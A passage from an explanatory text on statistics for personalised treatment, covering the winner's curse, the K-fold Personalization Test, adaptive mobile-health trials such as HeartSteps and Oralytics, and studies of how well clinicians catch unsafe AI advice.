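An average over 25 people has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points. If the clinic picks whichever exercise looks better for each type, its apparent gain over always prescribing A is zero when A looks better and equals the difference when B does. When the difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, this gain averages s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. With s = 2.83, the average gain is 1.1 points.

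Tailoring therefore appears to beat giving everyone A by about 1.1 points, though the true gain is zero. The apparent gain is positive unless A looks better for all 20 types, a chance of about one in a million. If the clinic ran an ordinary significance test that treated its policy as fixed beforehand, the gain would be statistically significant about four times in five.

Comparing the policy with the better-looking single exercise removes only a little of the false benefit. Each exercise has 500 people, so the better of the two overall averages is too high by only about 0.25 points. Almost 0.9 points of false benefit remain, because the clinic made 20 choices from small samples to build the policy but only one choice from a large sample to pick the single exercise.

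This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) warn in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that the curse gets much worse when a computer searches through complex policies based on many traits.

The curse can also lead a clinic to adopt a policy that makes patients worse off. Suppose A is really 1 point better for every type. The clinic will still pick B for about 36% of types, so its policy will be 0.36 points worse than giving everyone A, while appearing to be 0.7 points better. If it used the same data to choose one exercise for everyone, it would pick A 94% of the time.

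Li and Brunskill prove that the bias remains even when an analyst chooses cautiously, by picking the action with the highest lower confidence limit. If the analyst then estimates that action's value from the same data, the estimate is still too high on average.

### Testing on other people

The clinic can remove the false gain by choosing the policy with one set of people and evaluating it with another. Suppose it recruits another 1,000 people. Its policy prescribes B for about ten types because B happened to do better for them in the first data. In the new data, A is as likely as B to do better by chance in those ten types, so the expected gain is zero. Any one estimate will still be off by about 0.45 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

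Most researchers can't recruit again, so they split the data they have. With 500 people to choose the policy and 500 to evaluate it, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.63 points, and the policy is worse because it is chosen using half as much data. The result also depends on which people happen to be in each half.

The K-fold Personalization Test, which Li and Brunskill published in *Science* in July 2026, is designed to reduce these problems. In their experiments it works like this:

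1. Shuffle the people and divide them into six equal groups, or folds.
2. Use three folds to learn the tailored policy and the best single action.
3. Use two folds to learn a model of outcomes and, if nobody knows the probabilities already, a model of how likely each person was to get each action.
4. On the remaining fold, estimate how much better the policy does than the single action. The formula is doubly robust, and anyone who would get the same action either way counts as zero.
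5. Rotate the folds until each has been the evaluation fold once, and average the six estimates.
6. Reshuffle everybody, repeat the procedure 100 times, and average again. The standard error includes the disagreement between shuffles.
7. Divide the final estimate by its standard error. A result above 1.96 counts as evidence that tailoring helps.

Each rotation evaluates a policy on people whose outcomes were not used to choose it. Over the full cycle, everyone's outcome contributes to the evaluation, so the test wastes less data than a single split.

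However, each rotation learns a new policy, so the result estimates what tailoring would gain, not what any one policy would gain. A hospital that wants to tailor must then learn a final policy from all the data, and that policy's advice to an individual may be very unstable. Li and Brunskill found that fewer than 3% of people in each of their four datasets got the same recommendation from every policy the procedure learned. Complete agreement among hundreds of policies is a strict standard, but the low figure illustrates that an average gain can be much more certain than the individual recommendations behind it.

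### Four datasets

Li and Brunskill applied the test to data from job training, depression treatment, online courses and joke recommendations. They compared it with simpler methods, including one that learns a policy on a random half of the data and evaluates it on the other half. The last column shows how often that method found a significant benefit across 100 random splits.

| Data | People | Estimated benefit (± standard error) | Significant in K-fold test? | Significant half-splits |
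|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Corps, altered | 10,214 | $10.10 ± 2.77 a week | Yes | 89% |
| Depression | 647 | 0.1 points | No | 8% |
| Online courses | 199,517 | 0.18 ± 0.26 percentage points | No | 5% |
| Jokes | 48,447 | 0.134 ± 0.021 on a 5-point scale | Yes | 100% |

Li and Brunskill changed the data from a real trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for young people on low incomes, so that tailoring would help. For people aged 18 to 19, they added $30 to the weekly wages of those without training and subtracted $5 from the weekly wages of those with it. The test detected the benefit they had added, worth about $525 a year per person. This is good evidence that the test can detect such a benefit, but not that the real programme should select people by age.

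The depression trial randomly assigned patients to the drug nefazodone, a form of psychotherapy, or both. An earlier analysis tried to learn a tailored policy from 50 recorded traits, but the resulting policy recommended the combination for everyone. In the online courses, researchers tested whether short exercises, such as making a study plan, helped more students finish. Tailoring these exercises had little or no effect on completion.

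The benefit of tailoring was clearest in the joke data. The system chose one of ten popular jokes for each user based on that user's ratings of 90 other jokes, and it beat giving everyone the top joke by 0.134 points out of 5. But when Li and Brunskill repeated the test on smaller samples, it found a significant benefit only with 25,000 people or more. Few medical trials are nearly that large, so a trial of 647 patients could easily miss a modest benefit. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) examine a related test of whether personal data improve a model's predictions for demographic groups, and prove that the test's chance of error cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the size of the groups.

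Different splits of the same data gave different verdicts, so a single split was unreliable. The half-split method missed the planted Job Corps benefit in 11% of splits. A version of Imai and Li's method found a significant benefit in 7% of splits of the depression data and 11% of splits of the course data. A researcher who tried ten random half-splits of the depression data would have a 57% chance of finding at least one showing a benefit. Fixing the split before looking at the results would prevent this, but the verdict would still depend partly on luck.

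Li and Brunskill consider the positive results in the depression data probably false, but one of their own tests makes that less certain. Their main analysis used decision trees, which sort patients with a few yes-or-no questions. When they used forests, which combine many trees, the estimated benefit rose from 0.1 to 0.5 points and became significant. Both estimates are small, so the practical conclusion may be the same. But a researcher who tries several kinds of policy and reports the most favourable will reintroduce the winner's curse. A negative result rules out only the kind of policy that the researcher tried.

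Simulations are more informative about false positives because the true benefit is known. When the true benefit was zero, the half-split method and the adapted Imai and Li method each found a benefit in more than 10% of simulated datasets, while the K-fold test did so in no more than 5%.

### What the test assumes

The test requires the same conditions as other estimates from past data, including overlap and no hidden confounding. A randomised trial normally meets these conditions. The mathematical guarantee against false positives holds only for large samples, and only if one action is better on average than all the others and almost no one has two or more actions tied for best.

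The clinic with two equally good exercises breaks both of the last two conditions, as does any treatment that does nothing for a large share of patients. Li and Brunskill suggest first testing whether effects differ between people at all, since when two actions are equally good on average, personalisation can help only if effects differ. In one of their simulations where effects did not differ, the K-fold test still produced few false positives.

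A tie can also occur where tailoring is most valuable, such as when a treatment helps women exactly as much as it harms men. In simulations of this kind, the test detected the benefit of tailoring in 95 of 100 datasets when the effects were small and in all 100 when they were larger. These results are encouraging, but the data were simple and artificial.

Ties for the best single action may be common in practice. The altered Job Corps data had only two options, and the one more often picked as best was picked just 58% of the time. In the course data, the option most often picked as best was picked only 26% of the time. The guarantee may therefore not apply to either dataset, even though the test gave sensible answers for both.

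The test also covers only one decision per person, chosen from a short list of actions. It can't yet handle a dose that can take any value, or an app like HeartSteps that makes hundreds of connected decisions. Stanford AI for Human Impact's *kpe* provides free software for the cases the test covers.

### Choosing a policy that can pass a later test

Splitting the data gives an honest estimate, but it doesn't help find a policy that will do well. Bastani and colleagues therefore take the later test into account when they choose the policy. They look for policies with both a large expected gain and a high expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. They don't use the outcomes in the test data to make this choice, so the test remains fair.

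In one trial, 680,000 pharmacy customers received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. A model trained on data from about 475,000 of them predicted that sending each person their best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. Among about 203,000 other customers in the trial, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

The result was weak partly because the policy picked a single message for each person, and only about 4.5% of the test group, or roughly 9,000 people, had received that message. The new method stays closer to the trial's random choices where the evidence for a particular message is weak. One of its policies gave about half the people a single message and chose at random among a few messages for the rest. Its estimated increase was also 3.5%, but this one was significant. A more cautious policy, which chose at random for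 everyone, passed a stricter test, but its estimated increase was only about half as large.

The method therefore strengthened the evidence but did not increase the gain. The gain also doesn't show that tailoring helps, because Bastani and colleagues compared their policies with the trial's random mixture, which included people who got no message. All the learned policies sent almost everyone a message, which by itself could account for some of the gain. Comparing the policies with sending everyone the best single message would have shown whether tailoring helped.

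The team also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities. In one version, the city had no effect on anyone's chance of finding work, but the model still predicted large gains from choosing it carefully. None of the new method's policies passed the later test in that version, which is the correct result.

### When a model fails in the next trial

Testing a model on other people from the same trial removes the winner's curse, but those people share the trial's hospitals, entry rules and ways of measuring symptoms. The model may have learned patterns that hold only in that trial.

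This may explain the schizophrenia result mentioned earlier, where models did no better than chance outside the trial that supplied their data. Chekroud and colleagues (2024) trained the models to predict how patients in five trials of antipsychotic drugs would be doing after four weeks, as reported in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. Combining data from several trials didn't help either, according to the University of Cologne, whose researchers took part. Konigorski and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a basic conflict between tailoring a model closely to one setting and having it work in another.

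A simpler possible explanation is overfitting. *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) points out that one of the models had 217 predictors for only 1,513 patients, which raises the risk of overfitting. The paper puts that model's average balanced accuracy at 0.54. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of recoveries and non-recoveries that a model predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

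*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025), a later version by the same team, tested whether too many predictors could have caused the original failure. The team mixed patients from 18 trials before splitting them, so differences between trials couldn't cause a failure. One type of model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 with 33 predictors, which fell to 0.53 when the team added 104 meaningless simulated ones. This shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't prove it.

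With more patients and only the 33 predictors, a combined model reached 0.63, and 0.68 in three trials not used to train it. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) similarly reports that models trained on patients with established schizophrenia predicted remission in patients with a first episode of psychosis, and vice versa, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 to 0.66. *Applied pharmacogenetics to predict response to treatment of first psychotic episode* (2025) describes a Spanish-led project that plans to develop models on 700 patients and check them on 300 new ones.

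Models can therefore succeed in new trials, but the successes are modest. Suppose a model correctly identifies 68% of the patients who recover and 68% of those who don't. If 39% of patients recover, as in the three unseen trials, only about 57% of those predicted to recover will do so.

### Predicting recovery and predicting benefit

Even a model that predicts recovery well in every hospital may be no use for choosing treatment. Consider two invented groups of patients:

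| | Recover with drug | Recover with placebo | Benefit of drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Severe illness | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

A model trained on treated patients would correctly predict that mild cases are more likely to recover. A hospital that mistook these patients for the ones most likely to respond to the drug, and reserved it for them, would give it to the people who need it least.

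This mistake could easily occur with the schizophrenia data. Among patients with four-week results in the 18 trials, 36.4% of those on antipsychotics were in remission, compared with 31.1% of those on placebo. If we take these figures at face value, the drugs may have caused as few as 15% of the remissions among treated patients. A model could therefore predict remission mainly by identifying patients who would have improved without the drugs. The comparison is imperfect because 39% of the placebo patients had no four-week result, compared with 28% of those on antipsychotics.

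A factor that predicts outcomes poorly can still be useful for deciding whom to treat. Suppose a drug adds 4 points in half of patients and subtracts 4 in the other half, depending on a gene, while other causes make outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 20. The gene explains only about 4% of the variation among treated patients, so it predicts individual outcomes poorly. Yet giving the drug only to those it helps would raise the average by 2 points, while giving it to everyone would leave the average unchanged.

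To test whether a model predicts benefit, researchers can take a randomised trial that the model has never seen and divide the patients by what it recommends. Patients for whom it recommends the drug should do better on the drug than on the alternative, and the others should do better on the alternative. The second part is harder to pass, because a model can correctly separate patients who gain 20 points from patients who gain 5 when both groups should still get the drug. The schizophrenia studies scored their models on predicting remission or symptoms, which doesn't show whether the models predict benefit.

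## Systems that learn while they treat

The K-fold test handles one decision per person, so it can't assess an app that makes hundreds for each user. But such an app, unlike most clinics, can randomise each decision and record the probabilities, which produces evidence about its prompts while people are using it. If the app is also learning, this evidence is easy to misread, because what happened to a user yesterday affects what the app tries today.

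### Randomising every decision

A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant again at every moment when an app could act. *Feasibility of mHealth Strategies to Promote Use of Wrist-Worn Alcohol Biosensors*, a trial protocol, describes a simple one for young adults with HIV who wear a wrist sensor that detects alcohol. Every morning and evening for 30 days, software chooses at random among a message with a small gift, a message about how long the person has worn the sensor, and no message. Each participant is randomised 60 times and receives no message on about 20 of those occasions. The design resembles an n-of-1 trial with very short periods, but researchers usually average over participants as well as over moments.

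Statisticians call the main result of such a trial an excursion effect. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) defines it as the average difference between sending a prompt now and not sending one, when the trial's own policy chose all the earlier prompts. The effect therefore depends on that policy. A prompt that helps people who get one a day may only irritate people who have already had four, so the estimate may not hold if the app later sends prompts more often.

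The probabilities can vary from moment to moment, as long as the app records them. Suppose users typically walk 500 steps after an evening decision and 200 after a morning one, and prompts make no difference. If the app sends prompts on 80% of evenings and 20% of mornings, users will average 440 steps after a prompt and 260 without one, so the prompts will seem to add 180 steps. Importance weighting corrects this and gives an average of 350 steps with or without a prompt.

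In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used the same design to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. At steps such as a proposed change to a customer's order, software randomly decided whether a reviewer would check the step before it was carried out. They distinguish a review's effect when later steps are also randomly reviewed from its effect when no later steps are reviewed. The two can differ because a later review might catch the same mistake. Likewise, the benefit of a walking prompt at noon may depend on whether another follows at three.

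### How HeartSteps decides

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. For the first week, users only wore an activity tracker. In the second week, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.25 at each of five daily decision times. After that, a learning program set the probability. The analysis covers 90 days from the start of the second week.

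The program has a separate model of each user's response:

R = g(s)·α + A × f(s)·β + ε

Here R is the logarithm of the user's steps in the next 30 minutes, and A is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The term g(s)·α is what the user would do anyway in situation s, and ε is chance variation. The decision depends on f(s)·β, the advantage of sending a suggestion. This advantage can depend on how many messages the user has had recently, how much they have been using the app, whether they are at home or work, and whether their activity at that time of day has been steady or erratic over the past week.

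The program starts with estimates from a pilot study and updates them every night with the user's latest data. Each update produces a bell curve of plausible values for the advantage of sending a suggestion over not sending one, with mean m and standard deviation s. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the app would send a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that this advantage is above zero. It would therefore try both actions while it is unclear which is better, and nearly always take the better-looking one once little doubt remains.

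HeartSteps changes this in two ways. The advantage has to exceed a threshold η, which allows for the later harm of sending yet another message. The program then converts the resulting chance, p, into a probability between 0.2 and 0.8:

p = Φ((m − η) / s)

probability of sending = min{0.8, 0.2 + 1.6 × max(p − 0.5, 0)}

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the estimated advantage is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold is 0.05. Then p = Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.51. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.10 without changing the estimate, p rises to 0.93 and the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.8. When p is 0.5 or less, the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.2.

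### What the limits preserve and what they cost

Without limits, Thompson sampling would eventually almost never choose the action that looks worse. With the limits, the app will send a suggestion at least about 20 times in every 100 decisions and withhold one at least about 20 times, and no record gets a weight above 5. For the same precision, an 80:20 split needs about 1.6 times as many decisions as an even split, while a 99:1 split would need about 25 times as many.

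The limits also help the program detect changes. Suppose a user gets tired of the suggestions after two months. An app that always sent them would record fewer steps, but it couldn't distinguish the effect of stale suggestions from that of colder weather. Researchers can also use the data to estimate the value of policies that nobody had thought of when the trial began.

But to collect this evidence, the program must take the worse action 20% of the time, or about once a day, even after it has correctly identified the better one. Over the 83 days in which it makes the decisions, that is as many as 83 worse choices. If a suggestion adds 50 steps to a user's count, withholding one in five loses an average of 10 steps per decision. A user whom suggestions don't help will still get about one a day, and may start to ignore the app. In the text-message trial by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, people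 who received only a daily question about their mood answered more of those questions than people who also received tips.

Gazi and colleagues describe this as a general conflict. A program that does the most for its current users experiments only as much as benefits those users, while the best data for learning a policy afterwards come from pure experimentation. A walking app can set a fairly generous limit because a wasted prompt does little harm. Few people would agree to take, one day in five, a heart drug that their doctor believed was the worse option. Even HeartSteps has a safety exception and never sends a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicate that the user may be driving.

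### Did HeartSteps personalise?

After the trial, Ghosh and colleagues plotted the program's forecast for each user over time. The forecast, (m − η)/s, is positive when the program favours sending a suggestion. One user's forecast stayed positive after the first few days, whatever the situation. Another's was mostly positive when the user's activity had been steady and mostly negative when it had been erratic. These patterns don't necessarily show that the program had learned what suited each user, though they look as if they do.

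Such patterns can also arise by luck. If the app sends a few early suggestions just before walks the user would have taken anyway, the forecast rises. Each night's forecast builds on all earlier data, so one lucky week can keep it high for a long time.

To find out how often luck would produce these patterns, Ghosh and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Score each user by the share of days on which the forecast favoured sending. A user looks personalised if the score is at least 90% or at most 10%.
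2. Fit the response model to the user's real data, then set the effect of suggestions to zero. Keep the user's real situations and the unexplained ups and downs in their steps.
3. Run the learning program again on this artificial user, with new random decisions and nightly updates.
4. Repeat this 500 times for all users, and count how often a re-run contains at least as many users who look personalised as the real trial did.

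To test whether the program had learned to use one feature of the situation, such as location, they removed only that feature's influence on the effect of a suggestion. Users needed enough usable days to get a score, so the number of users varies:

| Pattern in the forecasts | Users who showed it | Re-runs with at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always for or nearly always against sending | 18 of 63 | About 20% |
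| Nearly always for sending | 17 of 63 | None |
| Depends on how steady activity has been | 39 of 60 | None |
| Depends on location | 7 of 12 | None |
| Depends on use of the app | 4 of 43 | Nearly all |

The first two rows seem to conflict. The explanation is that when suggestions had no effect, many users' forecasts were nearly always against sending, probably because of the threshold: a suggestion that does nothing can't make up for its later harm. Every re-run had more than one such user, while the real trial had only one. The real trial and the re-runs could therefore have similar totals for opposite reasons.

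The separate count is more informative than the combined result, and small changes to the cut-offs could alter only the combined result. However, Ghosh and colleagues introduced the separate count to refine the combined result, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a test planned beforehand.

They then compared each of the 18 users with that user's own re-runs. For 13 of them, a score as extreme as the real one almost never occurred by chance, while for the other five it was more common. The user whose forecast stayed positive scored 100%, which none of that user's 500 re-runs reached. Among 63 users, we would expect about three to pass a 5% test by luck, so most of the 13 are probably not flukes, but a few might be.

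Most users whose forecasts depended on activity had higher forecasts when their activity had been steady. For location, the forecasts mostly favoured suggestions at home or work, which agrees with the reanalysis of the first HeartSteps study that Rawat described, but only 12 users moved between places often enough for the test. The designers had also expected app use to matter, but the re-runs produced even more users with that pattern than the trial did. Ghosh and colleagues suggest the team reconsider how it defines this feature.

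### Learning, tailoring and walking more

The re-runs rule out one source of illusion, the program's own random choices. They use the same 63 users each time, so they don't show that another group would give similar results. They also depend on the response model being right, including its assumption that a suggestion's effect in a given situation stays the same. In the first HeartSteps study, the effect faded. If the model is wrong, setting the suggestion's effect to zero in it may not remove the real effect from the artificial data, and the comparison could mislead in either direction.

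The re-runs also differed from the trial in their data. During the trial, some sensor data arrived too late for the nightly update, so the program used estimated values. The re-runs used the real values.

A program's forecasts can also become more certain without improving anyone's health. Every user had the learning program, so there was no control group to show whether they walked more than they would have with random suggestions or none at all.

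Even if the forecasts are right, the result for the 17 users isn't strong evidence for tailoring. If suggestions help these users nearly all the time, an app that sent suggestions to everybody might do just as well. The results for activity and location are more relevant, but the score only measures whether the forecast is higher in one situation than another. As in the job training example, tailoring helps only if the better action also differs between the situations.

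Users' impressions can't establish whether tailoring works. In the exit survey of the Fitbit trial by Lee and colleagues, 37% of respondents in the learning group rated the customisation of the prompts favourably, a higher share than in the other groups. Yet by the second month, the trial could no longer show that the learning program increased walking more than random prompts did.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

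A learning program can distort even a simple average. Suppose an exercise relieves a patient's pain half the time. The program tries it once, drops it if it fails and tries it once more if it works. Half of all patients will then have a recorded success rate of 0%, a quarter will have 50% and a quarter 100%. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because patients whose first try works get a second try that can lower their rate, while those whose first try fails never get one that could raise it. Analysts could correct the average by weighting if the program kept at least a 20% chance of a second try after a failure, but a program that always drops the exercise leaves them no such tries to weight.

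HeartSteps learned from each user separately in this trial, so one person's results didn't affect another's suggestions. Many programs instead combine everyone's data to learn faster, as in the Fitbit trial, so users' results are no longer independent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual formula can then underestimate the standard error.

In an invented example, two kinds of prompt increase walking equally, but 10% of people who get kind A quit the app, compared with 30% of those who get kind B. A program tries each kind on 10 people, then gives the next 80 whichever seemed to increase walking more. Because both affect walking equally, chance determines which is chosen. If A is chosen, about 12% of the 100 users will quit, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval will run from about 6% to 18%. If B is chosen, about 28% will quit, with an interval from about 19% to 37%. Two teams could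 therefore run the same trial and get results that seem to contradict each other.

One remedy is to make the program's choices change gradually. In the example, a tiny difference in the estimates decided what 80 people received. Boltzmann sampling avoids such jumps. With two actions, it takes action B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−c × estimated advantage of B))

where c controls how strongly the program reacts. If c is 1, a change in the estimated advantage from −0.1 to +0.1 raises the probability only from 0.475 to 0.525. Both teams would then give about half their users each kind of prompt, and both would see about 20% quit. In simulations of a tooth-brushing app, *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found that Boltzmann sampling made statistical results more replicable than a rule that jumps, and earned about as much reward.

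Gradual choices alone don't make the usual formula correct, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a new one, the adaptive sandwich estimator. The ordinary version measures how much results vary between users and assumes users are independent. The adaptive version also accounts for the fact that with different users, the program would have learned a different policy and treated everyone differently. It remains valid even if the program's response model is wrong, which is useful because designers often choose a simple model so that the program can learn from little data.

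The method needs many users and a policy that would stabilize as their number grew. Gazi and colleagues add that it covers only some kinds of program, and they consider it an open question whether the results are trustworthy when a program mixes pooled data with individual learning. A team that can't meet these conditions could let the program learn from each person separately, as HeartSteps did, but each copy would then have much less data.

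### Oralytics

Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles used the tooth-brushing app, Oralytics, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Each patient took part for 70 days and had an electric toothbrush that recorded how they brushed. Twice a day, about an hour before the patient usually brushed, a program decided whether to send an encouraging prompt. The program was designed to increase brushing quality, measured as seconds spent brushing minus seconds spent pressing too hard.

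Because each patient had only 140 decisions, the team pooled everyone's data and updated one shared model every Sunday. After the trial, they checked this choice with a simulation built from the data of 72 patients. An engineering error had made the other seven patients' data unusable. Average brushing quality in the simulation was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without it. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is far too small to matter for dental health. A team that wanted simpler statistics could have given up pooling with almost no loss to the patients.

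They also used the method from *Did we personalize?* to examine 16 situations, with 500 re-runs each. The program had learned to favour an evening prompt for patients who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning prompt was ineffective for patients who had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In both cases, the forecasts moved clearly away from those in the re-runs, so the program's random choices are an unlikely explanation. The forecasts also rose steadily in a third situation, a morning prompt for patients who had been brushing poorly. The team could easily have counted this as a success without the re-runs, which looked much the same.

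These checks have the same weakness as those in HeartSteps. All the patients had the learning program, and the paper leaves the trial's main analysis of the prompts to a separate publication. The team planned to start a second phase, with a randomised control group, in spring 2025.

### Monitoring the program during the trial

If a learning program breaks down halfway through a trial, improvised repairs make it hard to say what the trial tested. The Oralytics team therefore wrote three backup procedures in advance:

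- Every morning, the system made a schedule of prompts for all of a patient's remaining days. If a new schedule failed to reach the phone, the app used the last one it had received.
- If the system couldn't make a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

The team needed all three. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 patients and then 24. The fixed probability of 0.5 is a sensible choice because the decision stays random with a known probability, so analysts can still use the data.

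A later paper, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team monitored Oralytics and MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults. The team sorts problems into three levels. Red problems harm users' experience or make the data less useful, for example when the program sends far too many prompts or its probabilities go outside the agreed limits. Yellow problems stop the program from learning or from using its latest policy. Green problems are gaps in the documentation that analysts will need later.

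Neither trial detected excessive prompts or probabilities outside the limits, but both had other failures. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few patients had any prompts scheduled. The learning program was working properly, but another part of the software hadn't waited for all the schedules and had sent some patients blank ones. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, which had 122 participants, staff removed some people who had signed up fraudulently. Nobody passed this on to the learning program, so one participant received the action meant for another. The team fixed the error within a day. Later, the MiWaves server ran out of memory twice, and the team added an automatic warning.

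Errors like these can affect the evidence as well as the users. If analysts don't know that a patient received a blank schedule, they may assume the program selected no prompt for those days. Good records let them exclude or correct such data.

Trella and colleagues deliberately limit the monitoring to technical failures, leaving out problems such as poor starting assumptions or a change in the population. A program could therefore run without technical faults, learn something false and never trigger an alarm, as long as it sent a reasonable number of prompts.

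Systems based on language models could be harder to check. According to Gazi and colleagues' survey from early 2026, no study had yet used a language model to choose from a fixed list of actions for real people while learning from the results. A model that simply writes its advice doesn't provide the probability that it would have given different advice, and most of the methods described here depend on that probability. Instead, the model could propose two or three acceptable actions, and separate software could choose among them at random and record the probabilities it used.

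## Overseeing a system that advises individuals

A hospital with neither a trial nor randomised records may still want to use a tailored system, with a clinician approving each recommendation. The argument for this is that the system is no riskier than a colleague's suggestion if a doctor can overrule bad advice, so nobody needs to show that the policy works.

Oversight depends on the doctor being able to recognise bad advice. Suppose a system recommends raising a sepsis patient's vasopressor dose by a fifth. The doctor can check that the dose isn't dangerous in itself and that the system is using the right blood pressure reading. She may also know things that aren't in the records, such as the patient's wish for comfort care only. But if she raises the dose, she can't see how the patient would have done on the old one, so she learns little from experience about which recommendations to trust.

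A person overseeing a tailored system can easily compare its advice with what she would have done herself, but the system can improve on her decisions only where it departs from them. If she rejects whatever looks unfamiliar, she removes the advice that could make the system useful, but if she trusts the system, she approves its mistakes.

### What reviewers catch

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 doctors as reviewers in a mock intensive care ward in London. Each doctor saw six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw advice they believed came from an AI system and could change their decisions. The researchers had written the advice, and in two of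 the six cases they made it unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

If a machine had been giving the doses automatically, the doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a second opinion. But they would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since more than one dose can be safe.

These conditions probably made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients. A third of the advice was bad, which would keep doctors alert. Suppose instead that 5% of a system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors reviewed them equally well. Unsafe advice would fall to about 1% of what they approved, but about 87% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

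Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors show that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but didn't spend more time on the system's explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They seem to have noticed the errors by recognising a strange dose, without investigating the reason for it. That would not help them catch a dose that looks normal but is wrong for the patient.

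Reviewers do much worse when the errors look plausible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with supposed AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had the image in front of them and a correct answer to find, but a doctor reviewing a treatment recommendation has no such answer.

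*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than usual. It also reports that explanations for AI advice don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians may have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did, so we can't assume they saw its best answers and rejected them. Still, physicians with access to the model did worse than the model did alone.

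*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports a more encouraging experiment. In it, 228 American critical care physicians made six complex decisions with advice from a system that had done badly on complex cases in past records. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that weak recommendations made physicians reconsider their own assessment. No real patients took part, so the scores depend on how the researchers decided which treatment was optimal.

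Whether review helps therefore depends on how bad the bad advice is. Suppose a system agrees with the doctor about 80 of 100 patients. For the other 20, its advice would improve the outcome by 10 points for 14 and make it worse for 6. The table shows the average gain per patient compared with the doctor's own choices.

| What doctors do with the advice | Bad advice costs 10 points | Bad advice costs 50 points |
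|---|---|---|
| Follow all of it | +0.80 | −1.60 |
| Reject it whenever they disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Stop 29% of the good and 83% of the bad | +0.89 | +0.48 |
| Stop 29% of the good and 50% of the bad | +0.69 | −0.51 |

Reviewers as perceptive as those in the London experiment turn a harmful system into a helpful one when its mistakes are severe, but they add very little when its mistakes are mild. In the mild case, slightly less perceptive reviewers are worse than none. Hospitals should therefore keep human review as a defence against gross errors, but they can't use it as evidence that the policy works.

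### Advice that no clinician sees

Many people ask language models about their health or money directly, so only the person who needed the advice reviews it. Before releasing a model, a developer can have someone judge its answers. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined in *Safe for Whom?* how much these judgements depend on knowing who asked.

They used posts from the website Reddit to produce 48 questions on eight themes, such as debt, weight loss and drinking. None of the questions contained personal details. For each theme, people with professional experience in health or finance invented nine users, three each with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. Another language model, o3, then scored the answers from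 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. The approximate scores were:

| User's vulnerability | Judge knows nothing about the user | Judge knows the user's circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | 5 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The pattern was similar for all three models.

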